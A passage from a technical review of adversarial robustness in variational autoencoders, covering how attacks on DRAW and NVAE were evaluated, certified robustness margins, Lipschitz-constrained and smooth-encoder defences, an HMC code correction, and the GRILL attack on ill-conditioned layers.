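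Therefore $v \le 1 - s$ and $h = s$, so the area is at most 0.5. An optimised attack with a much higher score did worse than blending, which suggests that the optimiser failed and gives little information about the model.

This is an inference, and it assumes that the model reconstructs blends faithfully. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues did not report such a test. A VAE trained on digits has no examples of a faint "1" on top of a faint "0" in its training data, so it might return one clean digit instead. That alone would not produce a high average. If the model returns the "1" until the blend is 90% "0", the area is about 0.9 for an attack from "1" to "0" but about 0.1 for the reverse attack, and a random pair is equally likely to go either way. To score near 1 against blending, a model would have to turn most blends into something far from both images. DRAW is unlikely to do this because it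 repeatedly compares the canvas with its input and corrects the difference.

The table also contains evidence that does not depend on blends. Seven combinations of model and dataset have at least one score above 50, and in six of them the other attack scored 40 or less on the same image pairs. On CelebA, for example, the latent attack on DRAW with attention and 16 steps scored 97 and the output attack 40. The latent attack therefore missed altered images that worked much better. The exception is the same model on MNIST, where the scores were 91 and 69.

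Researchers who test classifiers use a similar check. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, and if it doesn't, the attack needs improving. In the DRAW experiment, the attack with $C = 0$ had no penalty for distortion, so it could have used the target image itself as the input. Yet a curve with an area of 0.97 hardly comes down. Such failures are common in tests of classifiers. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) cites 13 defences whose robustness was overestimated even though they appeared after guidelines for testing them had been published. The confidence intervals in the 2018 experiment cannot reveal this kind of error, because they measure how much the scores vary between image pairs, and an optimiser that fails on every pair produces a narrow interval.

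The reason the latent attack failed is unclear. It worked normally on DRAW with one step, so the number of steps is an obvious possible cause. With 16 steps, the attacker has to match 16 code distributions, and each depends on what the model has already drawn. The problem may also lie in the gradients. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2025), in *ALMA*, argue that existing white-box attacks do not fully exploit the weak layers of autoencoders.

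A second group, Sun, Chen and Huang (2020), found a similar pattern on the same architecture in *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack*, which tested a defence that penalises large gradients during training. Without the defence, DRAW with attention and 16 steps scored 69 on MNIST and 93 on CelebA under latent attacks, but only 36 and 23 under output attacks. (These figures follow the paper's text. The column headings in the results appear to be swapped, since they contradict the text by assigning the larger gradients and lower scores to the defended models.) The 36 on MNIST suggests that the 69 in the 2018 experiment was also partly due to a weak attack, although Sun and colleagues trained their own copy of the model and may have used different attack settings.

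### Could any attack be both convincing and invisible?

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also inspected the attack results by eye. They drew five image pairs at random from each dataset, used the more successful type of attack for each model, and picked a result from the middle of each curve. The distortions were plainly visible wherever the output closely resembled the target, so they concluded that no attack was both convincing and imperceptible. Later attacks on newer models have disproved this as a general claim.

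The two groups disagree even about DRAW. Sun and colleagues write that imperceptible changes made the undefended model produce something similar to the target. They support this with a few examples, but an average score of 36 on MNIST implies much larger changes for a typical pair. If the curve falls in a straight line and then goes flat, a score of 36 means the attack must cover about 72% of the distance between the two images before the output matches the target.

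### Measuring similarity instead of distance

No measure has become standard. The review *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) lists the AUDDC alongside success rates and L2 limits on the input change. The AUDDC needs a target image, so it cannot score untargeted attacks. For those, *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) uses the L2 distance between the reconstructions of the original and altered images.

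In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak proposed replacing L2 distances with a measure closer to human perception, the multi-scale structural similarity index (MSSSIM). This index compares the structure of two images at several resolutions and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. They fix a perturbation budget and compute three similarities:

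- between the original and the altered input, which should be close to 1 if the change is hard to see;
- between the reconstructions of the original and the altered input, which should be low if the attack did damage;
- between the reconstructions of the target and the altered input, which should be high if a targeted attack worked.

A fourth measure, $\Omega$, compares the codes of the original and the altered input by their KL divergence, averaged over both orders.

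They tested these measures on NVAE, a hierarchical VAE that was then among the best VAEs at generating images. They made 45 altered images from 15 original faces and three targets. For each image, they tried to match the target's codes only at the top levels of the hierarchy, which they expected to control a face's overall look and not its details.

| Levels attacked | $\Omega$ | Target's and altered input's reconstructions | Original's and altered input's reconstructions | Original and altered input |
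|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 281 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 328 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 803 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.99 |

With two levels, the input hardly changed, and the output was far more similar to the target's reconstruction than to the original's. It took on features of the target such as hairstyle, smile and face direction. This only partly counts against the 2018 conclusion, because a similarity of 0.65 is still some way from matching the target face. An attacker who needs a specific document to appear on the receiver's screen would need a closer match.

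With eight levels, the attack failed by this measure because the output stayed slightly closer to the original, yet $\Omega$ was by far the highest. Part of the increase may come from comparing more levels. Either way, a large change in the code did not mean a large change in the picture.

The reverse happened with β-VAEs, which multiply the KL term in the training loss by a factor β. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, a larger β lowered $\Omega$, which made the encoder look more robust. But the attacked reconstructions were still closer to the target than to the original, and the attack distorted the inputs no more than before. A likely reason is that a larger β pulls all the codes towards the prior. The average KL divergence from the prior fell from 15.1 at β = 1 to 3.9 at β = 10. When the codes lie closer together, a smaller step gets from one garment to another, so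 $\Omega$ is hard to compare between models with different β.

In the later *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) left out the similarity between the two inputs because it is the same for every model under a fixed budget. They ran untargeted attacks and reported how similar the attacked input's reconstruction remained to the original's. For a standard VAE on MNIST, doubling the budget reduced this similarity from 0.70 to 0.36. A β-VAE scored higher on MNIST, at 0.75 and 0.50, but lower than the standard VAE on Fashion MNIST at both budgets.

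They also trained a classifier on the codes and attacked its predictions. With the smaller budget, this attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on MNIST from 90% to 8%, while the attack on the encoder with the same nominal budget left the reconstructions fairly similar to the originals. The two attacks had different goals, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they show how much the apparent robustness of the same VAE can depend on whether it is measured by the reconstructions or by labels predicted from the codes.

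## How much change a variational autoencoder can provably withstand

A VAE can look robust in a test because the attack was weak. A proof that no input change below a certain size does much damage would be better evidence than a test score, because it would also cover attacks that nobody has tried.

### A definition for outputs that vary

For a classifier, a robustness proof concerns the margin of an input, which is the radius of the largest ball around it in which the predicted label stays the same. This definition does not work for a VAE because its output is a set of pixel values, and almost any input change alters some of them slightly, so the radius would be zero. A VAE also samples its latent code at random, so its output varies even when the input does not change.

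Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, therefore asked only that the output stay within a distance $r$ more often than not. A model $f$ is $r$-robust to a change $\delta$ of the input $x$ if

$$P(\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \le r) \;>\; P(\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| > r)$$

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the first must be above ½. Lowering $r$ or replacing ½ with a higher threshold $m$ makes the condition stricter.

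For a VAE, they measure the distance from a fixed picture, the one that the decoder $g$ returns for the mean code $\mu(x)$. The robustness margin $R^r(x)$ is the radius within which every change passes the test:

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R^r(x) \iff P\big(\|g(\mu(x+\delta) + \sigma(x)\epsilon) - g(\mu(x))\|_2 \le r\big) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the encoder's random noise. Suppose a VAE reconstructs an unaltered digit 1,000 times and 900 of the pictures lie within $r$ of the fixed picture. A change that lowers the count to 600 still passes, but one that lowers it to 450 does not.

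A very noisy VAE can fail the test without any attack, so $r$ must not be too small. Camuto and colleagues give $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$ as a lower limit for $r$, where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the reconstruction's pixels, estimated to first order. Their proof shows only that this limit is sufficient, though they call it necessary. For a single normally distributed pixel with standard deviation 1, the formula puts the limit at about 1.41, although half of all draws lie within 0.67 of the mean.

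### Encoder noise and the slopes of the two networks

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the margin:

$$R^r(x) \;\ge\; \frac{\min_j \sigma_j(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(p_0)}{\|J(x)\|_F} \;+\; \text{higher-order terms}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability that the unaltered input gives a picture within $r$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. $J(x)$ is a table of how fast each coordinate of the encoder's mean code changes with each pixel. Its Frobenius norm, in the denominator, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

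The encoder's noise spreads the codes for $x$ into a cloud, and a share $p_0$ of that cloud decodes to acceptable pictures. An attack shifts the cloud. Because the proof assumes nothing about the decoder, it must cover the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates good codes from bad ones and is perpendicular to the direction where the cloud is narrowest. If $p_0$ is 0.9, this boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, and a shift of that length puts half the cloud on the bad side. Dividing the shift by the norm of the encoder's slope gives the corresponding change in the input. With a smallest standard deviation of 0.1 and a slope norm of 2, the margin is at least 0.1 × 1.28 / 2 = 0.064.

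A steep encoder therefore reduces the guaranteed margin directly. The decoder's slope does not appear in the formula, but it affects $p_0$, because a steep decoder turns the same noise into more varied pictures. More noise widens the cloud, which raises the bound, but it also lowers $p_0$, and the bound is zero once $p_0$ falls to ½. The bound is also zero without any noise, because nothing then limits how abruptly the decoder's output can change.

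The guarantee assumes that the encoder is linear near $x$. This is exact for networks with ReLU activations, which are piecewise linear, but only if the certified change stays within one piece. The guarantee also assumes that an attack affects the mean of the code and not its standard deviation. Camuto and colleagues support this with attacks on 25 images per model from three datasets, in which most of the damage came through the mean. They can calculate the bound for a model only after training it.

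### Measuring the margin by attack

To check the bound, Camuto and colleagues needed an attack that does as much harm as possible within a given radius. Their maximum-damage attack is an untargeted output attack:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le c} \; \|g(\mu(x+\delta) + \sigma(x+\delta)\epsilon) - g(\mu(x))\|_2$$

To estimate the margin of one image, they start with a large radius $c$, such as 10, and run the attack from several random starting points. They then sample reconstructions of each attacked image and measure the share that lies within $r$. If any attack pushes this share below the threshold, they reduce the radius slightly and try again. The estimate is the first radius at which every attack fails.

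This procedure can overestimate the margin, because a better attack might succeed at a smaller radius. The true margin should therefore lie between the theoretical bound and the measured value, apart from errors due to sampling and step size. Across five networks and 25 images on each of three datasets, the measured margins rose almost linearly with the bound.

Adding a constant between 0.1 and 1 to the encoder's standard deviation also increased the measured margin on MNIST, as the theory predicts. Penalising the encoder's slopes directly worked less well, because it made the VAE worse as a generative model.

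A β-VAE changes both quantities. Camuto and colleagues prove that its ideal encoder is proportional to $p(z)\,p(x|z)^{1/\beta}$. As β grows, the image has less influence on the code, whose distribution approaches the wide prior. The encoder's slopes also become smaller, and the measured margins grow. But the model becomes less accurate. In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, increasing β from 1 to 10 on Fashion MNIST raised the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how poorly the model fits the test images, from 233.9 to 250.6.

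The larger margins are compatible with that paper's successful attacks on β-VAEs, since a margin can grow and still be smaller than the change the attacker is allowed to make. A fixed $r$ may also favour a large β, because if all reconstructions become blurred and similar, one garment can turn into another without the output moving very far.

### Choosing the guarantee before training

In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) wanted a robustness margin that holds for every input and that the designer can set in advance. They suspected that VAE defences without a guarantee would fail against better attacks, as several classifier defences had.

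Their method limits the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and the decoder. A function with Lipschitz constant $M$ maps any two inputs to outputs that are at most $M$ times as far apart. The slopes in the earlier bound describe the encoder only near one image, but this limit holds everywhere, so the result needs no straight-line approximation.

Suppose that the decoder has constant $a$, the encoder's mean has constant $b$, and the encoder's standard deviations are a fixed vector $\sigma$. Two reconstructions can differ by more than $r$ only if their codes differ by more than $r/a$. The average squared distance between a code of the altered image and one of the original is at most $b^2\|\delta\|^2 + 4\|\sigma\|^2$. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, then gives a certified radius:

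$$R \;\ge\; \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-m)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|_2^2}$$

For example, take $r = 8$, $m = 0.5$, $a = b = 5$ and $\|\sigma\| = 0.1$, which are settings from their MNIST experiments:

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.5 \times 1.6^2 - 4 \times 0.1^2}}{5} = \frac{\sqrt{1.28 - 0.04}}{5} \approx 0.22$$

Barrett and colleagues derive a second bound from the tail of the chi-squared distribution and use whichever bound is larger. With codes of 10 numbers, the second bound is only 0.18 here. If the output must stay within $r$ 90% of the time instead of 50%, the first bound drops to 0.09 and the second to 0.16, so the certified radius is 0.16.

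In this formula noise only reduces the margin, whereas the earlier bound required some noise. Camuto and colleagues allow the decoder to change abruptly, so only noise can smooth out the result. Barrett and colleagues make the decoder itself smooth, so noise just adds to the variation in the output. In their experiments, the Lipschitz constants affected the measured margin far more than the noise did.

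To enforce the constants, they keep each layer's weight matrix orthonormal, so that it preserves or shrinks distances, and then multiply the layer's output by a fixed factor. For a three-layer network with a constant of 5, the factor is the cube root of 5, or about 1.7. They also replace the usual ReLU activation with GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values, because ReLU limits what such a constrained network can learn. They tested small, fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, all trained on a laptop.

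### How large the certified changes are

An L2 change of 0.22 is very small for a digit. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, it amounts to 0.008 per pixel, or two brightness levels out of 255. Kos and colleagues' latent attack on MNIST changed the input by 2.96 on average, about 13 times as much, though they attacked a different model.

The permitted output change, in contrast, is large. A distance of 8 is enough to turn 64 pixels from black to white, which could redraw a large part of a digit. This distance is an RMSD of 0.29, almost three times the ordinary reconstruction error of the MNIST VAE that Sun and colleagues trained. Halving $r$ from 8 to 4 reduces the certified radius from 0.22 to 0.11.

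Barrett and colleagues compared certified and measured margins for Lipschitz constants of 5, 7, 10 and 12. With the other settings of the example, the formula gives these radii:

| Lipschitz constant of both networks | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.04 |

Every measured margin was above its certified value, as expected, but Barrett and colleagues accept that their bounds may often be loose. In one illustration, a maximum-damage attack with a norm of up to 3 failed to ruin the digits that a Lipschitz-constrained VAE returned. Even if that model had Lipschitz constants of 5, a norm of 3 is more than 13 times the certified radius in the table. Some looseness is hard to avoid because the proof must allow for the encoder and decoder both stretching distances by the maximum amount, which a real model may never do for any image.

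On average, the constrained VAEs also had larger measured margins than a standard VAE. This is weaker evidence of robustness than the certificate, because a better attack could reduce the difference.

### What the constraint costs

Barrett and colleagues found a trade-off between robustness and reconstruction quality. Constants below about 5 harmed the reconstructions too much, and VAEs with constants above about 10 were no more robust than standard ones. In the table, constants from 5 to 10 correspond to certified radii between 0.05 and 0.22.

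The constraint also affects image generation. A decoder that can stretch distances only a little needs codes far apart to produce clearly different images, so the codes spread well beyond the prior. A code drawn from the prior may then fall where the decoder has had little training. Giving the KL term more weight, as in a β-VAE, reduces the spread.

All these guarantees cover only Type II attacks. They limit how much the output can change after a small input change, but don't require it to change by any minimum amount after a large one. An autoencoder that returned the same grey square for every input would have an unlimited margin, yet any two different images would satisfy the formula for a Type I attack on it. Lowering the Lipschitz constants moves a model closer to giving every input the same output, and work on classifiers has also found that robustness to Type I attacks can conflict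 with robustness to Type II attacks.

### Training smoother models without a certificate

Other defences try to make a VAE smoother without proving a radius. Willetts and colleagues explain the weakness of VAEs by imagining an autoencoder with almost no noise. Its decoder could work like a lookup table, with neighbouring codes standing for unrelated pictures, so a tiny shift of the code would be enough for an attack. With more noise, the codes of different images overlap, and the decoder can no longer give unrelated pictures for neighbouring codes without making large reconstruction errors.

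A β-VAE increases this overlap but loses a lot of reconstruction quality. Willetts and colleagues instead penalise the total correlation, $\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,\prod_j q(z_j))$, where $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole training set. The penalty is zero when the coordinates of the code are independent. On CelebA at β = 10, the resulting β-TCVAE had noisier codes than a β-VAE and fitted the data better.

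They ran latent attacks on models of simple shapes, chairs and 3D faces, and used KL divergence to measure how far the attacked code remained from the target's. This distance increased with β at first, but in many cases fell again when β became too large. As with DRAW, a large remaining distance could partly reflect a weak optimiser.

The β-TCVAE still reconstructs less well than a standard VAE, so Willetts and colleagues combined the penalty with a hierarchical model. A simple hierarchy did not help, probably because its decoder receives only the lowest layer of codes, so an attacker needs to control only that layer. Their Seatbelt-VAE passes all layers to the decoder and penalises the total correlation of the top one. In their example with Hugh Jackman and Anna Wintour, the attacked β-TCVAE returned a face that resembled neither, while the Seatbelt-VAE returned Jackman. Willetts and colleagues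 describe the Seatbelt-VAE's reconstructions as comparable to those of a standard VAE and often better.

Taylan Cemgil and colleagues train smooth encoders to give an image and its attacked version similar distributions of codes. Kuzina and colleagues list the published results on Color MNIST (MNIST with coloured digits), where an attacker tries to mislead a classifier that predicts the digit from the code. With one smooth encoder, accuracy was 89% at an L∞ budget of 0.1 but only 2% at 0.2. With another, apparently trained against larger changes, it was 92% and 87%. Kuzina and colleagues measured 4% and 2% for their own standard VAE.

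It is unclear how much smooth encoders worsen reconstruction. Their published squared reconstruction error is about 1,375, compared with 261 for the standard VAE of Kuzina and colleagues. That group suspects a mistake in the higher figure, and the two groups may also have used different implementations and test procedures.

*Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data* (2024) introduces a later method, RAVEN, which trains on noisy copies of the data and brings the codes of an image and its noisy copy closer together. The paper reports better resistance to several attacks with no loss of reconstruction quality, but it supports this with experiments, not a certified radius.

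### Correcting the code before decoding

Kuzina and colleagues leave the trained VAE unchanged and correct the code each time someone uses the model. They hypothesize that an attack moves the code to a place with low posterior probability, where the code explains the image poorly according to the decoder and the prior. If an altered "1" has the code of a "0", the decoder draws a "0", but the input still looks like a "1". They can use this mismatch to move the code back toward higher posterior probability.

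Their method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws samples from a distribution by simulating a moving particle. It treats the following quantity as the height of a landscape, where $x_a$ is the attacked image:

$$U(z) = -\ln p(x_a|z) - \ln p(z)$$

1. Start at the code that the encoder gives for $x_a$.
2. Give the code a random push and let it move through the landscape for several small steps, using the gradient of $U$.
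3. Accept the new code with certainty if the total energy (height plus energy of motion) has not risen, and with a lower probability if it has.
4. Repeat this many times, then decode the final code.

Kuzina and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the corrected codes can be from the original image's codes. It has three parts: the error from stopping HMC early, the encoder's ordinary approximation error, and the effect of the attack on the true posterior. Their result for the last part holds only in the limit of very small attacks, so the bound does not provide a certified radius.

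In the experiments, 50 images were attacked ten times each. The table gives the similarity between the reconstructions of the original and the attacked image, the accuracy of a classifier that takes the codes as input, and the squared reconstruction error without an attack. The β-VAE and β-TCVAE use the most robust of the β values 2, 5 and 10.

| Dataset | Model | Similarity, budget 0.1 | Similarity, budget 0.2 | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, budget 0.1 | Reconstruction error |
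|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 0.70 | 0.36 | 90% | 8% | 579 |
| MNIST | VAE with HMC | 0.88 | 0.76 | 76% | 25% | 478 |
| MNIST | β-VAE | 0.75 | 0.50 | 90% | 11% | 824 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | 0.70 | 0.46 | 86% | 5% | 828 |
| Fashion MNIST | VAE | 0.59 | 0.47 | 78% | 0% | 814 |
| Fashion MNIST | VAE with HMC | 0.66 | 0.54 | 56% | 14% | 764 |
| Fashion MNIST | β-VAE | 0.52 | 0.41 | 80% | 0% | 1,021 |
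| Fashion MNIST | β-TCVAE | 0.52 | 0.42 | 84% | 0% | 980 |
| Color MNIST (digit) | VAE | 0.36 | 0.19 | 100% | 4% | 261 |
| Color MNIST (digit) | VAE with HMC | 0.96 | 0.90 | 42% | 16% | 206 |
| Color MNIST (digit) | β-VAE | 0.75 | 0.50 | 88% | 8% | 366 |
| Color MNIST (digit) | β-TCVAE | 0.35 | 0.23 | 94% | 8% | 366 |

HMC gave the highest similarity on every dataset and reduced the ordinary reconstruction error by 6% to 21%. The β-VAE and β-TCVAE increased that error by 20% to 43%, and on Fashion MNIST they were less robust than the standard VAE. The single-layer β-TCVAE therefore did not show the consistent benefit that Willetts and colleagues found on other datasets. These figures do not include the Seatbelt-VAE.

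Kuzina and colleagues' defence, HMC, does not worsen reconstructions of unattacked inputs, but it can make classification less accurate. On Color MNIST, it lowered the accuracy for unattacked digits from 100% to 42%, although they write that the defence does not reduce performance on unattacked inputs. They had trained the classifier on the encoder's original codes, so a corrected code can produce a better picture and still be misclassified. HMC also slows the model down, and they tested up to 1,000 steps per image.

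These results assume an attacker who does not know about the correction. Kuzina and colleagues consider this reasonable because HMC needs the decoder, which an attacker may not have. But in the kitten scenario, the attacker has the whole VAE. Kuzina and colleagues also tried an attack that accounted for the HMC step and found it much harder to construct. They acknowledge, though, that more sophisticated adaptive attacks exist for classifiers and might also work on VAEs.

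## A stronger attack shows that earlier tests overstated robustness

The high scores that Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues reported for DRAW and Kuzina and colleagues for their HMC correction may partly reflect weak attacks.

In *GRILL* (gradient signal restoration in ill-conditioned layers), Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for weak attacks on autoencoders and an attack designed to avoid the problem. They called the attack ALMA when they first posted the work in May 2025, and had revised and extended the work by June 2026. Their untargeted attacks try to damage the reconstruction as much as possible within a fixed L∞ budget $c$.

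### How a layer can hide a better attack

To find out how to change the pixels, a gradient-based attack works backwards from the loss through every layer of the network. At each layer, it multiplies the gradient by the transpose of the layer's Jacobian, a table of how fast each of the layer's outputs changes with each of its inputs. Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has this Jacobian:

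$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.999 \\ 0.999 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If both inputs rise by 1, both outputs rise by 1.999. If the first input rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, the outputs change by 0.001 and −0.001. The layer multiplies a shared change by 1.999 and a difference between the inputs by 0.001. These two factors are the singular values of $W$. The condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, is 1,999 here. A layer with a condition number far above 1 is ill-conditioned.

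Suppose the later layers are ten times as sensitive to a difference between the two outputs as to an equal rise in both. The gradient arriving at this layer is then (1.1, −0.9), the sum of 0.1 × (1, 1) and 1 × (1, −1). Multiplying it by $W$ gives about (0.201, 0.199), which has almost no component along (1, −1), the direction to which the later layers are most sensitive. An attack that follows this gradient therefore raises both inputs almost equally.

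A gradient that was merely small would hinder the attacks less. All the attacks in the paper use the Adam optimiser, which adjusts each pixel's step to the recent size of that pixel's gradient, so the steps stay nearly the same even if the whole gradient shrinks a thousandfold. But Adam can't recover a direction that a much stronger one has obscured.

However, the small singular value also shrinks changes passing forward through the layer. Moving the two inputs apart by 1 barely changes the layer's outputs, so it has little effect on later layers. In a network made only of linear layers, the gradient would be accurate and an attacker would lose nothing by following it. Real networks also contain nonlinear activation functions, so the Jacobian changes as the input moves, and a direction that has almost no effect at the original image may do great damage a little further away. Krishnamurthy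 Ramanaik and colleagues aim to push the input out of the region where the layer is ill-conditioned. Experiments are needed to find out whether a better attack exists beyond that region, because the answer depends on the model.

Every encoder has some directions of this kind. One that compresses 784 pixels into 20 numbers has at least 764 independent directions in which a tiny change has, to first order, no effect on the code. Training can add more, because many methods limit the largest singular value of each layer, which determines how much the layer can amplify a change, but set no lower limit on the smallest. NVAE, the hierarchical VAE from the earlier tests, uses such a method, and many of its layers have singular values close to zero. The Lipschitz-constrained VAEs of Barrett and colleagues should be less affected, since their weight matrices are orthonormal and so have equal nonzero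 singular values, but the GRILL experiments did not include them.

A similar problem had already appeared in classifiers with quantized weights, which can take only a few values. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues explain that vanishing gradients made these classifiers look robust. The remedy was to rescale the logits before the classifier turned them into probabilities, but an autoencoder has no such step.

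### Multiplying the distortions

The two older attacks in their comparison maximise one distance each, where $x_a$ is the altered image and $\|x_a - x\|_\infty \le c$:

$$\text{output attack:} \;\; \max_{x_a} \Delta(G(x_a), G(x)) \qquad \text{latent attack:} \;\; \max_{x_a} \Delta(\mathrm{encoder}(x_a), \mathrm{encoder}(x))$$

The output attack's gradient passes through the decoder and the encoder, so an ill-conditioned layer in either can weaken it. The latent attack's gradient doesn't pass through the decoder, but it therefore contains no information about what the decoder will output for the new code.

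Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues first combine the two by multiplying the output distance $\delta^*$ by the distance between the codes, $\delta_z$. By the product rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla(\delta_z\,\delta^*) = \delta_z\,\nabla\delta^* + \delta^*\,\nabla\delta_z$$

For example, the codes might be 2 apart and the outputs 0.5 apart, and brightening one pixel might increase the output distance at a rate of only 0.0001 but the code distance at a rate of 0.8. The product of the two distances then grows at a rate of 2 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4002. Almost all of this comes from the second term, which uses a gradient that doesn't pass through the decoder. The attack starts from a small random change because both distances, and therefore the gradient of their product, are zero at the original image.

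GRILL extends the idea to every layer. A network of $n$ layers can be cut after any of the first $n-1$, with the layers before the cut serving as an encoder and those after it as a decoder. If $\delta_k$ is the distance between the original and altered images' activations after layer $k$, the attack maximises

$$\delta^* \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \delta_k$$

and its gradient is

$$\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \delta_k\Big)\nabla\delta^* + \delta^* \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \nabla\delta_k$$

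In a four-layer network with an ill-conditioned third layer, the gradients of $\delta_3$ and $\delta^*$ pass through that layer, but those of $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ do not. If the first layer is ill-conditioned instead, every gradient must pass through it, so GRILL cannot avoid that layer.

Adding $\delta^*$ to the other distances would also leave a usable gradient when $\nabla\delta^*$ vanishes. The advantage of multiplying is that the attack cannot neglect the output. Suppose the distances inside the network total 500 and the output distance is 5. Raising either by 5 would increase their sum by the same amount. With a product, raising the inner total to 505 increases the objective by 1%, while raising the output distance to 10 doubles it. However, the distances inside the network are still added together, so a layer with large activations can dominate the rest.

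To test the role of the multiplication, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues removed $\delta^*$ and maximised only the sum of the inner distances, $\sum_k \delta_k$. This attack was weaker on both models they tried, NVAE and DiffAE, especially NVAE. But they did not try $\delta^* + \sum_k \delta_k$, so the benefit could come from including $\delta^*$ rather than from multiplying by it. On NVAE, the attack also became stronger as they increased the share of cuts it used from 30% to 100%, and giving less weight to ill-conditioned cuts helped the optimisation.

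An early version of the paper includes an attempted proof that multiplying the two distances does at least as much damage as the output attack when the decoder is ill-conditioned. The argument shows only that the gradient does not vanish, and an attack with a nonzero gradient can still end at an image that does less damage.

### Results on undefended models

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attacked five autoencoders. They trained a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE on CelebA faces and downloaded pretrained versions of the other three. NVAE was also trained on CelebA. DiffAE was trained on FFHQ, another set of faces, and its decoder is a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in many steps. The masked autoencoder (MAE) was trained to fill in missing patches of everyday photographs from ImageNet.

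For each model and type of attack, they looked for a universal change, a single pattern added to every image. This is harder than fitting a new change to each image, as in the experiments described so far. They tried each attack with three distances: L2, cosine similarity (which compares the directions of two vectors but not their lengths) and the Wasserstein distance between batches of outputs or codes. They measured the L2 distortion of the reconstructions on 2,000 images per combination. Their algorithm fits the pattern to the test set, so the results do not show how well it would work on images the attacker has never seen.

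The table compares the best version of GRILL with the best older attack. The last column gives the largest gain when each model also used the HMC correction.

| Model | Ill-conditioning | L∞ budget | Gain without defence | Largest gain with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | severe, in many layers | 0.025–0.05 | 38–57% | 102% |
| DiffAE | severe, in the last encoder layer | 0.21–0.30 | 14–16% | 15% |
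| β-TCVAE | mild | 0.04–0.07 | up to 13% | 35% |
| β-VAE | mild | 0.04–0.07 | about none | 78% |
| MAE | mild | 0.05–0.09 | about none | none |

(The paper's wording for NVAE is ambiguous, but 38% and 57% are most likely the gains at different budgets.)

On undefended models, the results mostly fit the explanation. GRILL helps most on the model with the most ill-conditioned layers and little or not at all on two of the three mildly ill-conditioned models. The β-TCVAE is an exception, since GRILL gained almost as much there as on DiffAE, and Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues accept that the attack must have some other benefit. Five models are also limited evidence about conditioning, because they differ in architecture and training data. The condition numbers come from the layers' weights, whereas the theory concerns Jacobians, which also depend on the activation functions and the image.

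Direct measurements on NVAE and DiffAE showed that the older attacks' gradients stayed tightly clustered around zero throughout the optimisation, while GRILL's were larger and more widely spread. The larger size is weak evidence, because multiplying distances together changes the gradient's scale anyway. GRILL's gradients also had lower kurtosis, a measure of how much a sharp peak and a few extreme values dominate a distribution. This is more informative because kurtosis does not depend on scale. The older attacks also levelled off at a lower distortion, so running them for longer would probably not have closed the gap.

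However, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues ran no output attacks on NVAE or DiffAE, so their comparison on these models lacks an important baseline. Decoding is slow in both models, so every attack on them, including GRILL, used only the encoder. GRILL's $\delta^*$ was therefore presumably the distance between the final codes, not between the reconstructions. On DRAW with 16 steps, only the output attack worked, and an output attack might have done better than the latent attack on NVAE too. The NVAE result is good evidence that an ordinary latent attack can greatly understate the possible damage, but not that GRILL beats every older method.

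A larger L2 distortion also doesn't show what the reconstruction looks like, so the paper includes examples of changes fitted to single images. GRILL, with a budget of 0.03 on NVAE, produced faces that were no longer recognisable as the same person or had garish colours, while latent attacks often had no noticeable effect.

### Attacks designed around the Monte Carlo correction

An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. In the GRILL experiments, the attacker includes the correction in the objective:

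$$\max_{x_a} \; \Delta(D(x_a), D(x))$$

Here $D$ is the whole defended model, including the HMC correction. For each model, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues took the older attack and the version of GRILL that had each worked best in the tests without the defence, and optimised both against $D$.

GRILL's largest advantage was again on NVAE, where it caused up to 102% more distortion than the older attack. But HMC still reduced the damage overall. The percentages measure how much testing with the older attack would overstate the defence, not how much protection remains. If HMC had cut the older attack's distortion from 100 to 30, for example, GRILL's distortion would be about 61 with a 102% advantage, still well below 100.

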